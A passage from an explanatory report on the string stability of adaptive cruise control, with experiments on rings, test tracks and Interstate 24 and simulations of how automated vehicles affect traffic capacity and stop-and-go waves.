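*A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis, 2026) gives the same condition in different notation. Longer gaps and stronger reactions both help satisfy it.

With k₁ = k₂ = 0.2 and a gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, well below the 2 needed for stability, so the line is unstable. Oscillations slower than about one every 14 seconds grow, and faster ones fade. Growth is greatest near 0.3 radians per second, or one cycle every 21 seconds, where each car multiplies the swing in speed by about 1.12. A driver would hardly notice a 12 per cent increase over the car in front, but the swing is 2.2 times as large after seven cars and 10 times as large after twenty.

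Each car in this line behaves normally. A test with one automated vehicle following one lead car would show the follower's speed dipping slightly more than the leader's and then recovering smoothly. An engineer would have to compare the two cars' speeds, or test a longer line, to find the instability.

### What delay adds

Sensors take time to measure the gap and filter out noise. Gunter and colleagues add a delay τ to the measurements of the gap and the leader's speed, while the car still knows its own speed at once. The same derivation then produces a stricter condition for slow disturbances:

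k₁T (T − 2τ) + 2k₂ (T − τ) ≥ 2

With no delay, this reduces to the earlier condition. If the time gap T is no longer than the delay τ, neither term on the left can be positive, so no choice of gains will stabilise the line of cars.

Delay also makes an unstable line of cars amplify disturbances much more. With the gains above and a delay of half a second, the peak gain per car rises from 1.12 to about 1.34, and seven cars multiply a disturbance by 7.6 instead of 2.2. Half a second is well within the range of delays that Gunter and colleagues fitted, which ran from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds.

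Engines and brakes add their own delays, because a car doesn't immediately produce the acceleration its computer commands. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) derives the shortest headway at which a line of cars can remain stable despite these delays, when the cars receive data by radio from one or more vehicles ahead. Communication allows a shorter headway but can't remove the lower limit.

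### Longer gaps for everyone, or for one

A longer time gap T makes the line more stable but lowers the lane's capacity. With gains of 0.2, the line is stable only if every car keeps a gap of at least 2.32 seconds. At that gap and 30 m/s, the capacity formula gives about 1,410 vehicles an hour, compared with 2,080 at 1.5 seconds.

An engineer could instead keep the 1.5-second gap and raise k₂ from 0.2 to 0.52. The car would then respond more than twice as strongly to changes in the leader's speed, which passengers would feel. Theodosis and colleagues remark that controller gains such as k₂ are typically small in practice.

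Korbmacher and Tordeux found another way to reconcile throughput and stability. Throughput depends on the average time gap, but the stability of a mixed line depends partly on the sum of the squared gaps, so adding extra time to one car's gap improves stability more than spreading it over many cars. They proved that, for a closed loop of cars, the best arrangement under their stability condition is for one "buffer" vehicle to keep a long gap while the rest drive as close together as the rules allow.

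For twenty cars with gains of 0.2, Korbmacher and Tordeux's condition would let nineteen keep gaps of 1.5 seconds if the twentieth kept about 9, for an average of 1.9 seconds instead of 2.3. But the condition covers only the slowest waves, as they acknowledge. At one cycle every 21 seconds, the nineteen cars multiply a disturbance by 9 and the twentieth cuts it to about a third, so it leaves the line three times as large as it entered. Their simulations with two standard car-following models had better results, including one in which a line of 20 cars recovered from a jam. A 9-second gap is also about 270 metres at motorway speed, and on a road with several lanes other drivers would move into it.

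### Collision-free and still unstable

A line of cars can amplify every slowdown while every car stays safe. In the example, if s₀ is 2 metres, each car follows 47 metres behind the one ahead at 30 m/s. If the first car's speed then rises and falls by 0.5 m/s every 21 seconds, the twentieth follower's speed swings by about 5 m/s either way, between roughly 90 and 126 km/h. Its gap never falls below about 37 metres, and it never brakes harder than about 1.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking.

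Whether the cars collide depends on the size of the disturbance and the length of the line. In a long enough line, the equation would eventually produce a collision. Gunter and colleagues saw this in some simulated platoons, but caution that real cars have emergency braking, which their simulations leave out. Theodosis and colleagues work out when the equation alone rules out collisions. If the cars start with adequate gaps, one requirement is k₂ × T ≥ 1, and any gains that meet it also make the line string stable. In the example, k₂ × T is only 0.3.

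With the cruise equation alone, a guarantee against collisions also ensures stability. This is no longer true if engineers get the guarantee by adding a separate safety rule such as RSS, which allows any following behaviour as long as the gap is safe. Suppose each car in the example uses the unstable gains and has an RSS layer that assumes the following car brakes at 6 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s², so that the safe gap at 30 m/s is 42 metres. The first few cars never come near the limit, so the layer does nothing and the disturbance grows exactly as before. At around the tenth car, the swings become large enough to breach the safe distance. The rule then requires braking at 6 m/s² or more, where the cruise equation would have commanded about 0.5 m/s². RSS still guarantees that no car hits the one in front, but the car behind must now react to a hard stop instead of a gentle slowdown.

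Many traffic simulations use the Intelligent Driver Model, which brakes harder than the comfortable rate when the situation becomes critical. Kesting and colleagues describe it as collision-free, but Korbmacher and Tordeux call it notoriously prone to string instability when the maximum acceleration is small and the comfortable braking rate is high.

Stability doesn't guarantee safety either. Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, point out that a line of vehicles may damp small changes in speed and still become unsafe in hard braking, because braking force is limited. The derivation above assumes small disturbances and includes no such limit. Engineers therefore have to check the two properties separately. Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, chart the safe gains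 and the stable gains separately, then combine the charts.

Trakas and colleagues designed a controller that accounts for the limits of brakes and engines. They proved that it avoids collisions while keeping each car's speed within the range of the car ahead, plus a fixed offset. The offsets could in principle add up along the line, but in simulations with up to 100 followers, the largest departure from the leader's speed hardly changed with the number of cars. An earlier design by two of the three researchers also kept the gaps below a set maximum to help traffic flow. The newer controller can't guarantee this, because a car with limited power can't always close a gap in time.

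### Whether better cruise control adds capacity

Kesting and colleagues estimated how much a minority of cars with well-tuned ACC could add to a real road's capacity. They simulated a two-lane motorway with an on-ramp and gradually increased the traffic until it broke down, which they defined as more than 20 vehicles driving below 30 km/h. Human drivers kept fixed settings, including a time gap of 1.5 seconds for cars and 2 seconds for trucks, while the ACC cars adapted theirs to the traffic. When passing a bottleneck, the ACC cars cut their time gap by 30 per cent and raised their maximum acceleration by half. When leaving a jam, they halved the gap and doubled the acceleration.

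Each additional percentage point of such cars raised the highest flow before breakdown by about 0.3 per cent. The gain was about 7 per cent at a 20 per cent share and 16 to 21 per cent at a 50 per cent share, depending on the number of trucks. The flow out of a jam also improved, but by slightly less.

Nearly all of this gain comes from the shorter gap. When Kesting and colleagues raised only the acceleration and left the gap alone, the highest flow didn't improve. The capacity formula gives a similar result without simulation. If a fifth of the cars in a lane cut their gaps from 1.5 to 1.05 seconds, the lane's capacity at 30 m/s rises by 5.5 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate applies to cars that follow more closely than people do at the busiest points on the road. By the same formula, an automated vehicle that keeps a longer gap than the drivers around it would reduce capacity.

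Even a gain of 7 per cent can matter, because traffic breaks down abruptly. Kesting and colleagues report that in earlier simulations, a 20 per cent share of these cars could often prevent or delay a breakdown, while travel times in the same traffic without them at least doubled or tripled. These results depend on the model of human driving, and Kesting and colleagues note that other simulations of ACC have found both negative and positive effects.

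### Kerner's objection

The traffic physicist Boris Kerner disagrees with much of this approach. He thinks string stability is the wrong thing to check, because real traffic jams mostly begin in another way. Kerner (2016), in *Failure of classical traffic flow theories*, argues that free-flowing traffic near a bottleneck is metastable. Small disturbances fade, but a large enough one pushes the traffic into a slower state, which he calls synchronized flow, and the traffic stays there after the disturbance has gone. In his view, a road therefore has a range of flows at which traffic may or may not break down, rather than a single capacity, and the outcome depends on whether a large enough disturbance occurs.

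His best evidence comes from detectors on the German A5 motorway. A jam that formed farther down the road travelled backwards past an on-ramp where traffic had been flowing freely. After the jam moved on, traffic at the on-ramp stayed congested, although vehicle flow there was about as high as before. A fixed capacity does not easily explain this.

Kerner then simulated ACC cars among human drivers on a single lane with an on-ramp. The ACC cars used the equation above with a time gap of 1.1 seconds, and in his main comparisons their gains satisfied the string stability condition. The total flow was 2,320 vehicles an hour, below the limit of about 2,670 that the capacity formula gives for a lane of ACC cars alone. With only human drivers, the chance of a breakdown within half an hour was 37.5 per cent. A 20 per cent share of ACC cars with gains k₁ = 0.14 and k₂ = 0.9 reduced that chance to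 10 per cent, and with a 30 per cent share he saw no breakdown. These results fit the usual expectation that string-stable cars make breakdowns less likely.

With other settings that also pass the condition, k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.82 (the left side is 2.05), even a 5 per cent share of ACC cars made a breakdown more likely at the same flow, and a 30 per cent share made it more likely still. Long strings of ACC cars formed and began to absorb disturbances only at higher shares.

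A slow car joins from the ramp and leaves the car behind it with a gap much shorter than 1.1 seconds. A human driver in Kerner's model tolerates a range of gaps and matches the new car's speed. An ACC car brakes further to restore its set gap, so it slows down more than a person would, and so do the cars behind it. The larger k₁ is, the harder the ACC car brakes and the more likely a breakdown becomes. *Physics of Autonomous Driving based on Three-Phase Traffic Theory* (2017) reports that even a single ACC car of this type can set off a breakdown at a bottleneck.

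This is consistent with the stability condition, which applies to small disturbances in a line of identical cars. A merging car causes a sudden, large disturbance, and most of the cars around it have human drivers.

Making every car automated may not solve the problem either. Kerner (2023), in *Physics of Automated-Driving Vehicular Traffic*, simulated a two-lane road with only string-stable automated vehicles, which merged smoothly from the ramp at the speed of the car ahead. Traffic flowed freely until he raised the flow from the ramp by 180 vehicles an hour for two minutes, adding six cars. The road stayed congested after the ramp flow had returned to its earlier level. This time the cause was lane changing. Once traffic slowed, the cars bunched up at their one-second gaps, leaving less room to change lanes. Changes into the faster lane fell from 6.1 to 2.8 a minute, so fewer cars could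 escape the slow traffic.

Kerner goes too far in concluding that simulations built on the classical models can't show how automated vehicles will affect traffic, since those models don't reproduce how real breakdowns begin. His motorway data support the claim that free flow can be metastable, but they contain no automated vehicles. His findings about ACC also come from simulation, and they depend on his assumption that people tolerate a range of gaps. In the simulations by Kesting and colleagues, breakdown is also a matter of chance, and the flow out of a jam is typically 5 to 15 per cent below the highest flow before it, so the two approaches agree on more than Kerner suggests.

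They also simulated different cars. Kerner's ACC cars keep a fixed gap when someone merges, whereas those of Kesting and colleagues shorten it near a bottleneck. Kerner's proposed remedy also relaxes the fixed gap. Within a range of safe gaps, his system reacts only to the difference in speed, which amounts to setting k₁ to zero. The transfer function then reduces to k₂ / (z + k₂), whose magnitude can't exceed 1 at any frequency, so a disturbance never grows.

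Kesting and colleagues had already found a fault of this kind in the Intelligent Driver Model and changed the equation to fix it. In their test, two cars are driving at 80 km/h when one cuts in 10 metres ahead of the other. The following car brakes at up to 8 m/s² under the original model, about as hard as a car physically can, but never above 2 m/s² under the revised one. It avoids a collision in both cases, so a test that counts only collisions would not detect the fault.

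## Experiments with real vehicles

Car-following theory predicts that a small slowdown can grow into a jam with no outside cause. Researchers have tested this with real cars on closed tracks, quiet roads and a busy motorway. Most of the cars had either human drivers or ACC, so the results apply only indirectly to robotaxis.

### Jams without a bottleneck

Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, put 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 230 metres round, with no junctions or signals to cause a jam. They asked the drivers to keep a steady speed of about 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but small differences in speed grew until several cars at a time were stopping and starting. This band of slow or stopped traffic, called a stop-and-go wave, travelled backwards round the track while the cars drove forwards.

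Two other teams saw jams form from human driving alone, according to Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. Wu and colleagues used a similar ring, and Jiang and colleagues used a line of 51 cars.

A ring is a severe test because a disturbance can't leave it. Suppose each car's dip in speed is 5 per cent larger than that of the car ahead. In a straight line of 25 cars, a dip of 1 km/h grows to about 3 km/h by the last car, which is hard to tell from ordinary fluctuation. On a ring of 21 cars, the dip returns to the first car and keeps growing, and after four laps it would be 60 times as large if the cars had that much speed to lose. A ring can therefore expose an instability too weak to see in a short line, but it can't show how often jams form on a real road, where drivers join, leave and change lanes.

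### One controlled car on the ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether one car could remove a stop-and-go wave. They ran 21 or 22 cars, depending on the run, around a 260-metre single-lane ring. University employees drove all but one of the cars, with no special training beyond a safe-driving course. The remaining car could control its own speed while a person steered. In one run with 21 cars, a wave had formed by 93 seconds, and at 327 seconds the controlled car was damping it.

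*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review, reports that the wave disappeared soon after the car took over its own speed and came back when the human driver resumed control. This is strong evidence that the automated control removed the wave, because the track and the other drivers stayed the same and only one car's behaviour changed. If the wave had disappeared because the drivers became smoother with practice, it would not have returned.

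In some runs a trained driver controlled the car instead of the computer, so the experiment tested a style of driving that a person or a program can adopt. A car that holds a steady speed lets the gap ahead of it open and close, so the drivers behind don't have to brake and speed up with the wave.

One car in 21 is just under 5 per cent of the traffic, and Stern and colleagues treat the ring as a stand-in for a long road with a low share of automated vehicles. The ring favours the controlled car because other drivers cannot overtake it or move into the gap it leaves, and every wave passes it once a lap. On a motorway, a wave passes a given car only once.

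### Production cruise control from 2018

Cars on the market are not designed to damp traffic waves. The seven that Gunter and colleagues found string unstable were 2018 models from two manufacturers, six with combustion engines and one hybrid. In each test, a car with ACC followed a lead car through planned speed changes, such as a drop from 55 to 49 mph and back, while GPS receivers tracked both cars. Using data from more than 1,200 miles of driving, the researchers fitted a car-following equation with a sensing delay to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings, and all fourteen equations were string unstable.

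None of the cars came close to meeting the delay-adjusted stability condition, which requires a value of at least 2. The highest fitted value was about 0.55, for the hybrid at its longest gap setting. Because it reacts mildly, that car would need a gap of about 5.4 seconds to be stable. At their closest settings, two other cars had fitted delays (0.95 and 0.99 seconds) longer than their fitted gaps (0.82 and 0.55 seconds), so no tuning of their reactions could have made them stable.

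Gunter and colleagues tested one of these theoretical results with a line of real cars. Seven identical cars, with ACC at its closest following setting, followed a computer-controlled lead car at 50 mph. The lead car slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead of it, until the last car dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC worked, and the system handed control back to the driver. The slowdown grew from 6 mph to 25 mph over the seven followers, a factor of about 1.23 per car. If it had kept growing at that rate in cars whose ACC works down to a standstill, traffic would have stopped after about four more cars.

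In a simulation of the same line, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph. The fitted equation underestimated the real cars' instability, at least for this model.

Growth also depends on the car and its following-gap setting. In simulated lines at the closest setting, the worst model's ACC cut out once there were more than four vehicles, while the hybrid's stayed on in lines of up to 15. For most of the cars, the longest setting slowed the growth but did not stop it.

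Gunter and colleagues drove only above 25 mph, so their results don't cover slower traffic. They also didn't test human drivers for comparison, and they caution that ACC might amplify disturbances less than people do. The earlier study by Gunter and Janssen's team found that a 2015 electric car's ACC was unstable, but that moderately long lines of such cars would still damp some disturbances.

### Newer production cars

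Later tests mostly gave similar results. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews several, including one with five cars from four manufacturers that showed clear instability and another in which every car was unstable at every setting. The review also reports evidence that longer time gaps promote stability. This is compatible with the instability of Gunter and colleagues' cars even at gaps of about two seconds, because a car whose ACC reacts weakly needs a longer gap to be stable.

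The largest European collection of tests is OpenACC, a public database of speeds and distances recorded ten times a second at five sites, on closed tracks and quiet public roads. It covers up to 27 car models in lines of two to ten cars. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40 hours of this data to compare electric and combustion cars under ACC. The lead cars didn't all drive alike, so the researchers used an algorithm that stretches or compresses recordings in time to find segments where they did.

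The electric cars kept smoother speeds at shorter following distances. They had over 85 per cent fewer critical safety events, and emissions from their lines were up to 26.2 per cent lower. Geffen and colleagues attribute the difference to electric motors, which respond at once and can brake the car smoothly.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Geffen and colleagues split each line of cars into leader-follower pairs, so they measured how smoothly each follower drove, not whether a disturbance grew over ten cars. Their sample also had 269 electric followers and only 57 combustion ones.

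The finding that production ACC is unstable at short gaps has held up, while the results at long gaps are mixed. The short-gap finding is less certain to apply to a car sold in 2026, because the OpenACC database dates from 2021. Manufacturers don't publish their control software, so outsiders learn about changes only by testing the car again.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Several of the researchers behind the ring experiment later tested wave damping in ordinary traffic. Their consortium, CIRCLES, includes Vanderbilt University, UC Berkeley, Temple University and Rutgers University-Camden. It ran the test on Interstate 24 near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*.

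Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe the fleet of 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues. Hired drivers steered and supervised the cars, so they were really cars with modified ACC, although the paper calls them automated vehicles. A central program estimated the traffic ahead and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. In the Rogues, a small computer changed the ACC's speed and gap settings by electronically pressing the steering-wheel buttons. The aim was for a car to slow down before it reached a wave and arrive after the wave had partly cleared, so that the cars behind it had less reason to stop.

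The system had two limitations. The commercial traffic data it used was about three minutes old, and stop-and-go waves usually travel backwards at 15 to 20 km/h, so a wave could have moved up to a kilometre. The researchers tried to correct for this with more recent speed reports from their own cars. The software also never set the ACC speed below 20 mph. Since that speed is only a maximum, a Rogue in slower traffic followed the car ahead, and the software could adjust only the gap.

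The test took place on a four-mile stretch where 276 roadside cameras track every vehicle. More than 150 drivers took turns in the cars during the morning peak. The researchers split the fleet between two routes because they worked out that sending all the cars round a single loop would probably jam an exit ramp.

The waves did not disappear, and Lee and colleagues had not expected them to, because so few of the cars on the road were theirs. Their published evidence of an effect consists of particular episodes. On 16 November, a wave weakened as it met two cars with the controller on, grew as it passed four with the controller off, and weakened again when it met several more with the controller on. That morning's worst patch of fuel use also coincided with a cluster of inactive controllers. The controllers were on for 38 per cent of the time that day and 78 per cent the next, when no similarly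 large patch of high fuel use appeared.

The episodes fit the ring result, but they are weak evidence. Two mornings can differ in demand and weather, and by chance. Bad traffic could also have led drivers to switch the system off, so the inactive controllers may have been a result of the conditions that wasted fuel rather than their cause. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between the days to growing driver confidence and more reliable communication, but that doesn't settle what happened within each morning. A stronger design would have switched the whole fleet's controllers on and off on randomly chosen days or half-hours. Lee and colleagues present their analysis as a first look and give no overall figure for fuel saved or delay avoided.

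*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a more focused result from the same project. One car, driving under a different controller in one of the motorway's four lanes, reduced the oscillations in speed around it and the differences in speed between vehicles. This is the nearest open-road equivalent of the ring experiment. It shows that a single car can have a measurable local effect even where others are free to overtake, but it doesn't show the effect on total travel time.

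The cameras kept recording after the test. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses their data from nine weeks of weekday mornings in 2024 to generate more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories through real waves. It estimates the emissions that smoothing could avoid, since no controlled car smoothed these waves.

### Human drivers and simulated cruise control

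None of these tests directly compares a line of human drivers with a line of ACC cars. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) attempt this comparison in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* and conclude that people do better. Their human data are recordings of 25 cars driving in single file on a straight road in Hefei, China. They had no real line of ACC cars that long, so they simulated one. They kept the recorded speed of the lead car and replaced the 24 human followers with identical simulated cars, using the equation and settings that Gunter and colleagues had fitted to a 2018 production car.

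In the run that Zhou and colleagues feature, the human line had no organised wave, but the simulated line developed six bands of slow traffic that travelled backwards and grew. They then compared four runs, ranging from calm to heavily disturbed. The two lines had about the same average speed in each run. The last two columns of the table give the root-mean-square acceleration, an average that counts braking and speeding up alike and gives large values more weight.

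| Run | Fuel, human line (litres per 100 km) | Fuel, simulated ACC line | Ratio | Acceleration, human line (m/s²) | Acceleration, simulated ACC line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 6.1 | 28.5 | 4.7 | 0.33 | 6.2 |
| Mild disturbance | 6.3 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 0.35 | 6.7 |
| Strong disturbance | 7.4 | 32.0 | 4.3 | 0.47 | 8.5 |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 8.2 | 22.1 | 2.7 | 0.31 | 3.2 |

The ratios of 2.7 to 5 are hard to believe as estimates for real cars, because in three of the four simulated runs the cars must have braked harder than real ones can. Zhou and colleagues limited the simulated cars to accelerating at 3 m/s², and real cars can't brake much harder than 8 m/s². If a car ends a run at roughly the speed it started at, these limits keep its root-mean-square acceleration below √(3 × 8), or about 4.9 m/s². The acceleration columns show higher values for those three runs. The fuel estimates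 count only acceleration, but the cars had to speed up again after braking that hard, so the fuel figures are probably too high as well.

The simulation also uses the fitted equation outside the conditions in which Gunter and colleagues tested it. They drove above 25 mph (40 km/h), and four of their seven cars had ACC that switched off below that speed, but three of the four runs in Zhou and colleagues' comparison average less than 30 km/h. The test with a line of eight real cars supports the claim that this kind of ACC amplifies slowdowns, by a factor of about 1.23 per car at 50 mph. It does not support a fivefold rise in fuel use.

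The results for human drivers also have a weakness, because Zhou and colleagues chose the featured run from a larger set. They describe the four runs in the table as extending to "strongly amplified oscillation". In the run with a strong disturbance, the human followers spent 15 per cent of the time below 5 km/h, even though their average speed was 45 km/h. Human drivers therefore didn't always damp disturbances in Hefei, and they didn't on Sugiyama's ring or in Jiang's line of 51 cars either.

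These results conflict less than they appear to. The featured line had only 25 cars on a straight road, so a weak instability had little chance to grow before it passed the last car. On a ring, the disturbance keeps circulating and has more time to grow. The ring also fixes the total space, at about 10 metres per car for Sugiyama and 12 for Stern, so a driver can take a longer gap only by shortening someone else's. Drivers seem to need enough room to absorb small disturbances without creating waves.

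Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this. In a separate test, 11 people each followed the same lead-car pattern several times, for 109 runs in all. The longest gaps they left grew slowly with speed up to roughly 24 km/h and much faster above it, which gave drivers spare distance to absorb a slowdown before braking. The production ACC cars in OpenACC showed no such change and kept a nearly constant time gap. The explanation resembles Kerner's argument that people accept a range of gaps while ACC keeps to one. It is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether changing the gap rule would make the waves go away. They also simulated identical cars, whereas a real line of ACC cars would mix models and settings.

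Zhou and colleagues state that their benchmark is commercial ACC, not full automated driving, and that adaptive or learning-based systems may behave differently. Their result is therefore not evidence that robotaxis destabilise traffic. A direct comparison would have the same line of cars follow a lead car through the same driving pattern twice, first with ACC on and then with people driving.

### What closed tests can show

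Closed tests can isolate a cause because researchers decide what changes. Gunter and colleagues gave every ACC car the same sequence of lead-car speeds, so differences in the cars' responses must come from the cars. In the ring experiment, researchers switched one car's control on and off and kept everything else the same. Crash records can't isolate a cause this way, because a robotaxi fleet and the human drivers in its benchmark never face exactly the same traffic.

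The same control limits how well the results apply to ordinary roads. Each of the closed tests used a single lane, so they leave out lane changes, which Kerner's simulations suggest can determine whether a jam lasts. The drivers also knew that they were in an experiment. An effect that appears in a line of seven identical cars at their closest setting may be much weaker on a road where one car in seven uses ACC, at whatever gap its owner prefers. Closed tests can establish that a mechanism exists and measure its strength per car, but estimating its effect on a city's traffic requires other evidence.

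Few experiments of this kind involve robotaxis, mainly because researchers have limited access to them. Researchers can rent a car with ACC, set its following gap and drive it behind a lead car. Robotaxis belong to their operators, who can change the software at any time, and a passenger can't set the following gap or line up several of the vehicles on a test road.

String stability may also be the wrong thing to test first in a robotaxi. Traffic lights on city streets break up lines of cars before a wave can grow much, and a robotaxi is more likely to affect the drivers behind it by stopping abruptly for a pedestrian or waiting a long time at a junction. On a closed track, researchers could put several ordinary drivers behind a robotaxi, move a dummy pedestrian into its path, and record how hard each driver brakes and how much time each driver loses. They would then repeat the run with a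 person driving the lead car. An operator with its own test track could do this without waiting for a regulator to ask.

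## Simulations of mixed traffic

The Interstate 24 test put 100 controlled cars into ordinary traffic, far too few to show what would happen if half the vehicles on a road were automated. No road has such a mix yet, so researchers simulate one. Their forecasts range from more than double today's road capacity to longer travel times for everyone. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how automated vehicles follow other cars.

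### How a simulation works

A microscopic traffic simulation tracks each vehicle separately. The analyst supplies a road layout, the trips people want to make on it, a driving rule for each type of vehicle, and a penetration rate (the share of vehicles that are automated). The computer then updates every vehicle's position in small time steps.

The Intelligent Driver Model is a common choice for human drivers. It sets a car's acceleration as

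acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + T × v + v × c / (2√(ab))

The car's speed is v, the driver's desired speed is v₀, the gap to the car ahead is s, and the speed at which that gap is closing is c. The driver's maximum acceleration is a, and b is a comfortable rate of braking. The desired gap s\* combines the standstill gap and time gap from the capacity formula with an allowance for closing in on a slower car.

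Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 18 m/s. Its driver wants to travel at 30 m/s and keep a gap of 1.5 seconds plus 2 metres, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². Because the car is closing on the one ahead, the intelligent driver model gives a desired gap of 46 metres, so the car brakes at about 1.6 m/s². A tenth of a second later, its speed is 19.84 m/s and the gap is 29.8 metres. The simulation repeats this calculation for every car at each time step. A separate rule determines when cars change lanes, though many studies simulate only one lane.

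Analysts measure simulated traffic much as a road agency measures real traffic. Virtual detectors count passing vehicles to give the flow. Each car's departure and arrival times give its travel time, which analysts use to calculate delay. On a chart of speed by place and time, stop-and-go waves appear as bands of low speed that move upstream over time.

Sadid and Antoniou (2024), in *A simulation-based impact assessment of autonomous vehicles in urban networks*, simulated the morning peak in central Munich. They adjusted the Intelligent Driver Model until its travel times on several major roads were close to the real ones, and this gave the simulated human drivers a time gap of 1.0 second. They let traffic build up for 15 minutes before collecting data, and ran each scenario 12 times because results vary randomly between runs.

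They could not calibrate the automated vehicles in the same way, because they judged the available recordings too few and too tied to particular places. Instead they used settings that an optimisation program had found in their earlier work. Many forecasts have this imbalance, with simulated human drivers that resemble real ones and automated vehicles that follow assumptions about how they should behave.

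### Forecasts built on assumed gaps

In the capacity formula, a shorter gap means more vehicles per hour, so the gap an analyst chooses determines much of the result. *MIXSim* (Haris and Roncoli, 2026) presents a model of city streets that tracks the number of vehicles in each short stretch of road instead of each car. To show how capacity depends on the mix of vehicles, the paper uses a gap of 0.9 seconds for automated vehicles that communicate with each other and 3.0 seconds for human drivers.

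One of their worked examples uses a 30 km/h street where each stopped car occupies 5 metres. The formula gives 1,000 vehicles an hour for human drivers and 2,400 for automated ones. With the 1.0-second gap that Sadid and Antoniou calibrated in Munich, the human figure rises to 2,250, and the advantage of automation shrinks from 140 per cent to 7 per cent, even though the automated vehicles are the same in both comparisons.

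*Influence of connected and autonomous vehicles on traffic flow stability and throughput* (Talebpour and Mahmassani, 2016) became a model for much of the later work. Earlier studies had often failed to distinguish automation from communication, so Talebpour and Mahmassani simulated three types of vehicle, each with its own acceleration model: ordinary cars, cars whose human drivers receive data from other vehicles and the roadside, and autonomous vehicles.

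Some of their assumptions were cautious. An autonomous vehicle relying on its own sensors must assume that an obstacle lies just beyond their range, which limits its speed. With a range of 120 metres and braking at 4 m/s², for example, it could travel at no more than about 31 m/s, even if it reacted instantly. They also assumed that human drivers watch several vehicles ahead, which makes traffic more stable.

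In their simulations, both technologies improved string stability, but automation still did more than communication to stop waves forming. Throughput could rise substantially at certain penetration rates. *Autonomous Vehicles and Connected Vehicle Systems*, which uses a similar three-way division, adds that the effects on throughput and stability are minor while few vehicles have the technology.

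These simulations were forecasts about vehicles that nobody could yet test in large numbers. Gunter and colleagues tested 2018 production cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC), a simpler technology, and found that the cars amplified disturbances at every setting. This shows that quick electronic reactions don't guarantee stability, though it doesn't refute forecasts about fully automated vehicles.

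### A car that learns to follow

Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, trained driving software by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The software lost points for getting too close to a collision, driving jerkily and speeding, and gained points for saving fuel and keeping a target gap. They trained it to follow lead cars from 938 episodes recorded on a Californian motorway in 2005.

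Kumar and colleagues then built a stream of traffic by using each simulated car as the leader for the next. They set the time gap at 1.5 seconds and varied the share of cars that the software drove. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the rest.

| Share of automated cars | Capacity (vehicles per hour) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | |
| 25% | 1,609 | +0.8% |
| 50% | 1,614 | +1.1% |
| 75% | 1,632 | +2.3% |
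| 100% | 1,716 | +7.5% |

Most of the gain comes only once no human drivers remain. If each type of car kept the same average headway in mixed traffic as on its own, a 50 per cent share of automated cars would give about 1,650 vehicles an hour, rather than the simulated 1,614. Kumar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the variable behaviour of human drivers, which holds the automated cars back.

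The gap between cars affected capacity more than automation did. When every car was automated and 60 per cent of them kept a 1-second gap, with the rest split between 1.5 and 2 seconds, capacity was 1,773 vehicles an hour. When 60 per cent kept a 2-second gap, it was 1,508. The difference of 265 is more than twice the gain from replacing all the human drivers.

Even the 7.5 per cent improvement may be partly due to how the simulation models human drivers. In the Intelligent Driver Model, drivers travelling steadily at 60 per cent of their desired speed keep a gap about 7 per cent longer than the nominal one. The learning software receives its highest reward for keeping exactly the nominal gap. Kumar and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother driving, but they didn't separate the two explanations. They also tested only one simulated lead-car pattern and no lane changes, so the result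 provides little evidence about merges.

### Following behaviour taken from recordings

Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, started from recordings of real vehicles, including self-driving test fleets (Waymo Open Dataset, Argoverse 2 and Lyft Level 5) and production cars with cruise control (OpenACC). They cut the recordings into about 10.6 million four-second segments and sorted them by which kind of vehicle was following which.

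For each segment, they used the first two seconds to estimate the settings of the Intelligent Driver Model and checked its predictions against the next two. The average error was 0.33 m/s in speed and 0.41 m in gap. Because the same equation is used for every vehicle, any difference between people and machines has to come from the fitted settings. The table gives two of the averages, pooled over all speeds.

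| Follower | Leader | Segments | Fitted time gap | Fitted maximum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Automated | 2.01 million | 1.43 s | 0.38 m/s² |
| Automated | Human | 2.42 million | 1.99 s | 0.58 m/s² |
| Human | Automated | 2.70 million | 1.01 s | 1.43 m/s² |
| Human | Human | 3.52 million | 1.35 s | 0.82 m/s² |

These averages combine opposite results at different speeds. Automated followers kept longer headways than human followers at 10 m/s (36 km/h) but shorter headways at 20 and 30 m/s.

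Lyu and colleagues trained a second model to generate settings for any given speed, headway and pairing, so they could fill a simulated lane with varied but realistic vehicles. They changed both the share of automated vehicles and their order. At a 50 per cent share, for example, automated vehicles can travel in long groups or alternate with human drivers.

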